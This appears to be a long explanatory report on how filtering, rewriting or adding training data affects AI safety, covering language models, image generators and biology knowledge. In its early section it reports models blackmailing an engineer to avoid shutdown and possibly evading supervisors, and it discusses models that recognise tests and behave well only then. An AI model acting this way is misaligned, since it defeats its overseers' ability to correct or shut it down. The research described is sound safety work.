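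Filtering helped in every case shown, and the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the gain, because a rival method that removed a different fifth of Alpaca only lowered Llama3.1's rate of harmful responses from 61.75% to 58.25%. But only Llama3 on Alpaca returned close to its original rate. The same 10,000 Alpaca examples did much less damage to Llama3 than to the other two models, so a dataset that seems safe for one model may not be safe for another. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama3's decline in safety on Alpaca as not obvious, though its rate of harmful responses nearly doubled.

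The highest-scoring examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, including one about views on parenting. Another high-scoring example explained how to fake a fever to get out of school, even though the data was supposed to be harmless. Low-scoring examples were mostly short tasks with a definite answer, such as saying whether cats have wings. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama3 on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, it gave harmful responses 1.5% of the time, less than before fine-tuning.

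But a developer who wants a chatbot to brainstorm or give advice can't train it only on questions about cats. The reported results of the filtering test covered safety but not usefulness, and a model that complies with fewer harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, as happened with the 2,000 safety examples.

### Putting unusual situations into training

Some alignment researchers instead want to add difficult situations to the training set. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues argue that good behaviour has to carry over to tasks and domains that a model did not see in training. A chatbot that has learned to be polite and decline crude requests may later control a company's email account. Its conversations may not have prepared it for a case in which it could finish a job faster by evading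 its supervisors.

The proposed examples would cover more kinds of decisions, such as whether to evade supervision, in more varied settings. If a model's training examples show honest choices only in short chats, it may not learn to be honest elsewhere. ChauffeurNet's altered paths served a similar purpose in driving by exposing the network to situations that good drivers rarely get into.

The main objection is that a language model may detect that a situation is invented. Whether a skid is simulated makes no difference to a car's steering network, but a language model's training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests. An elaborate dilemma in which the model suddenly has the chance to seize control of a company may look like a test. Training could then teach it to behave well when a situation looks like a test, and it would pass later tests for the same reason. Supporters hope that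 more varied and realistic examples will make invented situations harder to detect, but checking whether this has worked requires more unusual situations, which may also look like tests.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some evidence on the proposal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up earlier experiments in which models from several developers, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data came from ordinary chats. Anthropic's companion post of the same name concludes that the misconduct came largely from the pretrained model, and that later training had not discouraged it enough.

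The researchers trained Claude on situations in which a user, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight. These were less similar to the blackmail test than the close copies they could have used. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of this test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. Training for these later models also changed in other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the new examples alone.

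Demonstrations alone were often not enough. In findings that MarketNews reposted, Anthropic said it got better results by also teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand summary, reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical reasoning to the responses cut it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on difficult dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. If those figures are right, a small dataset can still be effective, provided it contains hard cases.

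What a small dataset teaches also depends on the training before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic trained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models learned different values, which they applied to subjects such as art and transport. In a more realistic test, the same kind of preparation helped fine-tuning on one-question chats improve behaviour in complex tasks where the model acts as an agent.

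The evidence by 2026 suggests that a few good examples can set a model's style, but that developers need to include difficult cases in the training data if they want the model to handle them well. It is less clear how far this applies in real use. Anthropic found improvements on tests that it had kept out of training, which is better evidence than success on familiar ones. Still, a model that never blackmails anyone in a fictional dilemma would get a perfect score whether it had learned not to blackmail people or had learned to recognise the dilemma.

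## Removing toxic text from language models

A model fine-tuned on a few good examples keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including how people insult each other. Many developers have therefore tried to remove toxic text from the pretraining data. "Toxic" usually means profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. Developers want a model that won't write such text but can still recognise it.

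### A list of bad words

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a public collection of English web pages that developers have used to train many language models. Its creators filtered an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One filter dropped every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed.

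*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 8% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion), because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A single listed word was enough to remove a page, so long pages were more likely to be removed. If a listed word turned up once in every 20,000 words (an invented rate), the filter would remove about 2% of 400-word pages and 18% of 4,000-word pages.

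The researchers then used software to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

To see which identities the list affected most, they searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated a score for each:

score = log [ P(page has the term and is removed) ÷ (P(page has the term) × P(page is removed)) ]

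A term scores zero if it makes no difference to a page's chance of removal, and above zero if pages containing it are removed more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than racial and ethnic terms. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

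The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with software trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. If that software partly relies on swear words to tell dialects apart, its estimates would exaggerate the gap. Even so, a word list cannot account for who is speaking, and this one includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence.

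After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English. Judging by the removal rate, the share would have been only about 0.11% without the word list, so most of the scarcity had other causes. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text, partly because hateful writing often contains none of the listed words.

### The cost to minority dialects

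Removing these pages matters if it makes the finished model worse for the people who write that way. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues tested several ways of making a model less toxic by measuring its perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log P(each token, given the ones before it) )

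A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts text as badly, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The detoxified models had much higher perplexity on toxic tweets in White-aligned English, as intended, and somewhat higher perplexity on harmless ones. Distribution shift probably caused part of this side effect, since the methods were developed on online comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues then ran the same test on harmless tweets in African American English and on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

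*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that detoxified models did worse on text from minority groups. It also covers *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), in which Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the training data did. But Xu and colleagues found that this more effective method also harmed performance on minority text the most. A model with this weakness might translate or search such text badly, even if it never produced toxic text itself.

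### Producing abuse and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues also trained a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They used Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, to score every document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They tried five thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one. They trained one more model without the least toxic documents, and another without the documents that the C4 word list would catch.

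To measure toxic output, they had each model write 25 continuations of the beginning of a text and counted how often Perspective scored at least one of them 0.5 or higher. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of labelled examples. The table shows the C4 results as changes from a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
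|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Containing a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed 39% of the data. Even then, about one in five harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The classifier was a better filter than the word list. With its threshold at 0.5, it removed slightly more data and harmed recognition equally, but it reduced toxic output by 35%, compared with 26% for the word list.

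The loss in recognition averaged 5.2% but was larger on difficult cases. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. On the hardest set, which people had written to fool classifiers, the strictest filter cut the score from 84.2% to 75.6%. The score fell even though every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples of abuse.

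Filtering toxic text out of the training data reduces a model's ability to detect such text as well as its ability to produce it, because the model learns both from the same examples. A model trained on fewer insults has less chance to learn the coded slurs, stereotypes and contemptuous jokes it needs to recognize in order to spot abuse.

The smaller amount of data doesn't seem to explain the loss in recognition. Longpre and colleagues also removed more than half of C4 with a filter for low-quality writing, and recognition improved by 1.8%. Toxic output rose by 9.6%, perhaps because well-written text can still contain toxic language. In the Pile, a second dataset they studied, books scored among the highest for quality but also had the most profane and sexual content. A toxicity filter that scores documents by their language may therefore remove many novels.

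One weakness of these results is that they rely on Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output. If Perspective fails to detect a certain kind of abuse, that abuse would stay in the training data and go uncounted in the output. Each model was also trained only once, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance, though the drop in toxic output is much too large to be explained that way.

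Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity and use later methods to control what it writes. For a model meant to detect abuse, they even recommended removing the least toxic documents.

### Adding toxic text to make it easier to control

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussions. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

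Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction among the model's activations (its internal numbers), like the direction for complying that Zhang and colleagues calculated. Steering the model away from toxicity means pushing its activations in the opposite direction while it writes. If the direction for toxicity is nearly the same as the one for, say, religion, steering will also disturb what the model writes about religion.

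A sheet of paper has room for two arrows at right angles, but a third must overlap with at least one of them. A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For two arrows v and w, each of length 1, the overlap is:

overlap = |v · w| = |cos(angle between them)|

If the angle between the two arrows is 20 degrees, pushing the model one unit along the first also moves it 0.94 units along the second, compared with 0.17 units at 80 degrees. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, and they suspected that concepts rarely seen in training are more entangled.

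The researchers first tested how the amount of training data affects entanglement in a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns from a group that was rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. In Olmo-1B, they checked how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations. Average accuracy was only slightly higher in the version trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but there were more parts of the model where the classifiers were especially accurate, and those parts are the best places to steer.

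The next table compares the clean version with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which responded best to steering. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts, and the toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the model predicts that text less well.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
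|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan version was more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean version, and its loss barely rose. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on Toxigen but raised perplexity sharply, from about 14 to 25.

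A fair comparison uses versions with about the same loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan version with medium steering scored 8.19, far better than the 19.82 of the clean version with strong steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan version scored 14.28 and the clean version 13.33, so the 4chan text gave no advantage. The benefit is clearest with light steering, and its size depends on the test.

The 4chan text also helped with more common methods of reducing toxicity. Li and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, toxicity on Toxigen was 38.86 for the clean version and 27.45 for the 10% version. Ordinary fine-tuning also favoured the 10% version, but by less than two points. They also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to get around safeguards. The attacks worked 46% of the time on the clean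 version and 38.5% on the 4chan version, a gap that could be due to chance.

These were small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Reflection used for Beam. The best share of toxic text could be very different in a large model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. The approach also depends on the later controls staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off the steering, leaving a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

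### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can also keep the subject of a harmful page while changing how the page treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used a language model to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. One page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. The published part of the rewrite mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts too.

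They turned the pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. They then rewrote those conversations as articles on ethics, which they called moral education. Finally, they inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, software estimates how likely the tag is to follow each possible continuation and drops the riskier half.

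They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data and gave them all similar refusal training. After this training, the models seemed about equally safe. Qi and colleagues had shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests.

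| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and filtering of continuations | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned to respond to them. The safest text also covered fewer topics, which may have contributed. The timing of the warning tags mattered a great deal. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

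Longpre and colleagues, whose strictest filter halved toxic output, measured how often a model became abusive when it continued a text. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model would carry out a harmful request, so the two results don't conflict. A filter can make abusive language less common without teaching a model to refuse a polite request for help with fraud.

The rewritten data didn't lower scores on standard tests of ability. It is less clear whether it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful found none. The method also requires a language model that can read harmful pages well enough to rewrite them, so at least one model has to learn from the material being kept from the new one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), covered in a later section, also adds synthetic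 text to pretraining, but its text is about AI systems themselves.

### The censorship objection

A filter removes whatever its owner labels as harmful. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making models safe also give governments and companies better tools for censorship. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies filter training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never meant to censor anything. Western models avoid some subjects when users write in simplified Chinese, because state censorship has shaped much of the text available in that script.

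Pretraining filters are especially worrying in this respect because they are hard to undo. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around a refusal, but it can't bring out a fact that the model never learned. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that such prompts protect people's access to information, much as virtual private networks do under internet censorship.

The best reply is that censors have much easier options. Ball and Hackemann themselves rate pretraining filters as the hardest method to misuse, because misuse requires control of the whole training process, enormous computing power and considerable expertise. A government can instead ban a foreign model or order a company to block certain answers. Keeping research on toxicity filters secret would barely slow such a government, and it would leave other developers with cruder tools such as the C4 word list. This reply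 is weaker where a company is already training a model under state orders, because adding political terms to an existing filter takes very little work.

Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they also want better tests for suppressed information and want developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors. Dodge and colleagues' audit shows why disclosure matters, since they could find the missing pages on same-sex marriage only by comparing C4 with a version made without the word list. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a safety report card showing how much harmful text it contains. But the card would cover only the text left after filtering, so a dataset stripped of all criticism of a government could still score very well.

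## Image generators trained without explicit or violent pictures

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, then produces new pictures from written prompts. Developers often remove explicit and violent pictures from the training data, hoping the model will be unable to produce similar ones. But some pictures are unsafe only because of how they combine ordinary things, so a model might produce one without having been trained on anything like it.

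### Filtering DALL-E 2

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned images after using classifiers to remove sexual and violent ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the classifiers started from a few hundred examples per category. People then labelled images the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and images similar to those the classifiers were known to have missed.

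OpenAI chose strict thresholds because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule.

OpenAI checked the effect of filtering by training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy almost exclusively men. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

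OpenAI corrected this by making some of the remaining images count more in training. A second classifier estimated whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and each image got this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered, given the image) ÷ P(filtered, given the image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data would count four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories rather than learn the filter's exact rule. Reweighting brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values. However, it can only emphasise images that are still in the dataset, so it can't restore a pose if the filter has removed every picture of it.

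For the next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual imagery. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. An early version could still produce sexual content, so OpenAI added other safeguards, including a classifier that checks finished images. OpenAI can enforce such checks because it runs the model itself.

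### What Stability AI confirmed about anatomy

Stability AI publishes the parameters of its Stable Diffusion models, so it relied more on the training data. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered that data with a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1, which is very strict.

Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that the company had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography, Fortune (2022) reported. The concern was presumably that a model that had learned both could combine them. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Mostaque told users who protested that they could fine-tune the model on explicit content themselves, which would teach it what had been left out of its training data.

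Two weeks after the release, Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) confirmed that the old filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and made good pictures of people harder to get. Hugging Face's model page, *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, gives the new cut-off as 0.98. Stability AI said version 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better, but it also had more training, so the looser filter may not explain all of the improvement.

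The cause of bad anatomy is less certain for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024. Users quickly posted pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies. Many blamed the removal of adult images from the training data, as did Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Stability AI wrote in its research paper on the model that it had filtered out explicit images. But 404 Media could not confirm that this caused the problem (*Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*), and Stability AI did not respond to questions.

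In its July *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". A strict filter could have made those poses rare, but the company didn't say that it had. The shortage of people in version 2.0's data is confirmed, but the link between filtering and version 3's anatomy problems is a plausible conjecture.

### The *No Safe Dose* experiment

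The Stable Diffusion versions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of a filter. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the same model from scratch on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, to measure how that share affects what the model produces.

The researchers started with 7.94 million images made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in nine categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed these images to make a 0% dataset, and duplicated them to make 5% and 9.6% datasets. They also made three smaller datasets. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, with 256 images per step.

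The researchers then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, meaning prompts likely to draw out unsafe images. They used LlavaGuard to assess the resulting pictures.

| Unsafe share of training data | Dataset size | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.85 million | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
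| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.24 million | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |

With ordinary prompts, the training data made no measurable difference. With adversarial prompts, unsafe output rose with the unsafe share, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Friedrich and colleagues summarised the results for all prompts with a dose-response curve, where p is the unsafe share in per cent:

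unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The second term is zero when p is 0, half its maximum when p is 1.2, and never more than 10.6. The curve's exact shape is uncertain because the researchers fitted four numbers to models with only four different unsafe shares.

The unsafe rate rises most steeply with the first few unsafe training images, so even a small number missed by a filter can matter. In a follow-up test on 4,000 of the prompts, the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images had an unsafe rate of 20.0%. Removing about half of those images lowered the rate to 18.4%, and removing all of them lowered it to 15.6%. Filtering out half the unsafe images therefore achieved only a little over a third of the reduction that came from removing them all.

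The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they were part of a dataset of 7.94 million images, and 26.2% when the dataset had 1 million. A model that trains for a fixed number of steps also sees each image more often if the dataset is smaller, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers trained a model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

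Filtering also reduced nudity more than violence. Going from 1.2% to 0% cut the rate of images judged to show nudity from 4.54% to 2.71%, a drop of 40%. The rate for violence fell by only 9%, from 5.47% to 4.98%. A model may need examples to learn what an unclothed body looks like, but it can put together a violent scene from people and objects that appear in harmless pictures.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. Newer models produced more unsafe images overall, but the rate for nudity stayed flat. This is consistent with developers filtering mainly for sexual content.

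### Why unsafe output remained at 0%

When the researchers removed from the training data every image that LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe. They call this remainder a floor, and they tested several explanations for it by training more models on data that also contained no images labelled unsafe.

| Change to the 0% model | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
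| Also removing images that any of three other classifiers flagged | 13.6% |
| Training on filtered real images | 23.1% |
| Increasing the model to 3.6 billion parameters | 16.3% |
| Using CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| Using SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images. However, most of the floor remained when the model was retrained after the stricter filter had removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues add that a majority of the other classifiers flagged only 1% of the original 0% dataset, which they consider far too little to explain the floor. That argument is weak on its own, since their main experiment showed that 1.2% can add four percentage points. The retrained model is better evidence that missed images explain only a small part of the floor, although all four classifiers could have missed the same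 unsafe images.

The floor might also have been caused by training on synthetic images. To test this, the researchers took 1.5 million real images from the web and removed those that LlavaGuard flagged. Training on the rest raised unsafe output to 23.1%, so the problem is not limited to synthetic data. The reason for the increase is unclear, because the real images also differed from the synthetic ones in subject matter and captions, and the researchers did not train a model on real images that had passed all four classifiers.

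Model size had little effect. Tripling the number of parameters changed the floor by 0.3 points, though the effect could be larger in much bigger models.

The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture, mattered more. Other developers had trained the encoders on their own data, and the researchers left them unchanged, so filtering the images did not change what they had learned. Replacing the usual encoder, T5-Gemma, with CLIP lowered the floor slightly. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe concepts, lowered it the most, to 9.6%.

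The researchers also looked for an "unsafe direction" in the output of the encoder, T5-Gemma, like the toxicity direction in the steering experiments on language models. The rate of unsafe output was 16.8% with this direction removed and 15.6% without the change, a difference within the margin of error. This rules out that direction as the source of the floor, but the encoder could carry unsafe concepts in a more complicated way.

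Friedrich and colleagues conclude that much of the unsafe output that remains after filtering comes from the generator's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures, which is a form of reconstruction. They reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations. Researchers could test it directly by removing one harmless element, such as red liquids, from the training data and checking whether particular unsafe scenes become rarer.

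Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture also depends partly on chance. The researchers ran 256 of the test prompts 16 times each on the 0% model. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 2% did every time, and the rest did only some of the time. A user who keeps trying would therefore succeed more often than the single-attempt rates suggest.

### How far to trust the automatic judges

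These results depend on a classifier, LlavaGuard, to decide which pictures are unsafe. LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and judged the output, as a single classifier did in Longpre and colleagues' toxicity study, so any kind of unsafe picture it fails to recognize goes undetected in both.

Friedrich and colleagues reduced this problem by also running the three other classifiers on the output. These flagged 9.2%, 9.2% and 19.3% of the 0% model's output as unsafe, compared with LlavaGuard's 16.6%. All four gave higher rates for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images, which supports the claim that filtering helps, but how much unsafe output remains after filtering is much less certain.

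The classifiers also differ in what they flag as unsafe. LlamaGuard flagged 12.8% of the training images, ten times as many as LlavaGuard, but flagged fewer of the 0% model's pictures than LlavaGuard did. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, another of the four, is known for false alarms. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided it for that reason, and Schramowski also co-authored *No Safe Dose*.

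Badly drawn pictures can also cause false alarms. After a quarter of its training, the 0% model had an unsafe rate of about 30%, roughly twice its final rate. The early rate was probably higher because LlavaGuard mistook malformed shapes for something unsafe, not because the model was better at depicting violence then.

But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole floor. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of pictures made from ordinary prompts. Switching from CLIP to SafeCLIP also cut the floor by a third with almost no change in measured image quality, which would be surprising if LlavaGuard were flagging pictures only because they were badly drawn. Having people review the flagged pictures would give a better estimate.

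When the researchers repeated the 0% experiment with different random seeds, unsafe output ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with an average of 21.8% for the 1.2% dataset. The exact range is doubtful because the first row and first column of the published grid are identical for both datasets, which looks like a copying error. If the range is roughly right, the stricter filter's 13.6% could be partly due to chance. The results for SafeCLIP and the real images fall outside that range.

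None of the judges tests whether a picture is illegal. The researchers could not lawfully train or test models on child sexual abuse material, so their results don't show how well filtering prevents models from generating it.

### Image quality and later fine-tuning

Filtering did not measurably harm image quality. Friedrich and colleagues used FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and where lower scores are better. The 0% model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model 27.9. Measures of how well pictures matched their captions and how much people would probably like them also hardly changed.

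This doesn't settle the argument over how Stable Diffusion draws human anatomy. The filter removed only 1.2% of the images, while Stability AI's strict filter had removed many images of people. A general quality score could also miss damage to a few unusual poses.

Fine-tuning weakened the protection considerably. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The 0% model's unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. Unsafe output from the other models trained on about 8 million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points.

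Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's refusals, but these image generators did not refuse requests to begin with. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which raised the measured rate of unsafe output. The model trained on the original 1.2% dataset reached 26.6% after fine-tuning, and the benefit of removing every flagged image shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. SafeCLIP, the safer text encoder, kept more of its advantage. In a separate comparison of 0% models, fine-tuning raised unsafe output to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and 24.5% with T5-Gemma.

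## Removing dangerous biology from a language model's reading

When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on harmless pictures, about two thirds of the benefit of filtering disappeared. The benefit lasted longer in a language model when the filter removed specialist knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data, then tried hard to put the knowledge back. The team came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

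O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose refusals are easy to train away and whose copies nobody can recall. Other researchers had designed safeguards to survive retraining, but a few hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the model's parameters) or fewer could consistently undo them. O'Brien's team expected filtering to last longer.

### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

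Testing the models on real weapons instructions would have been dangerous, so the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public exam of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions cover subjects close to what a weapon maker would need, such as virology and laboratory techniques, but the answers are harmless in themselves. One question is which viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The exam comes with 24,453 research papers on the same subjects, which the researchers used as examples of what their filter should remove, and 66,360 papers on general biology, which they used as examples of what it should keep.

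A high score shows that a model knows relevant facts, but not that it could help someone make a weapon, which would also take planning and practical skill.

Multiple-choice exams also let a model score well above chance without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would get 25%. Three language models that were shown the four options without the question still scored between 50% and 55%.

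O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. If the models had been guessing at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

They also made a completion test, in which the model sees the question but not the list of options. Software then calculates how likely the model is to produce each of the four answers:

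score of an answer = (1/N) × sum of log P(each token, given the question and the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so without dividing by N, a long answer would nearly always score lower than a short one. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model is shown each option separately, so it can't choose by comparing them. The researchers dropped 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as one whose options include "Both A and C", and kept 1,076.

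### Sorting 400 million documents

The filter began with a word list. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to pick out scientific terms that appeared in 15,231 of the papers on dangerous subjects but rarely appear in ordinary text, and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled collection, which left 6,178 terms.

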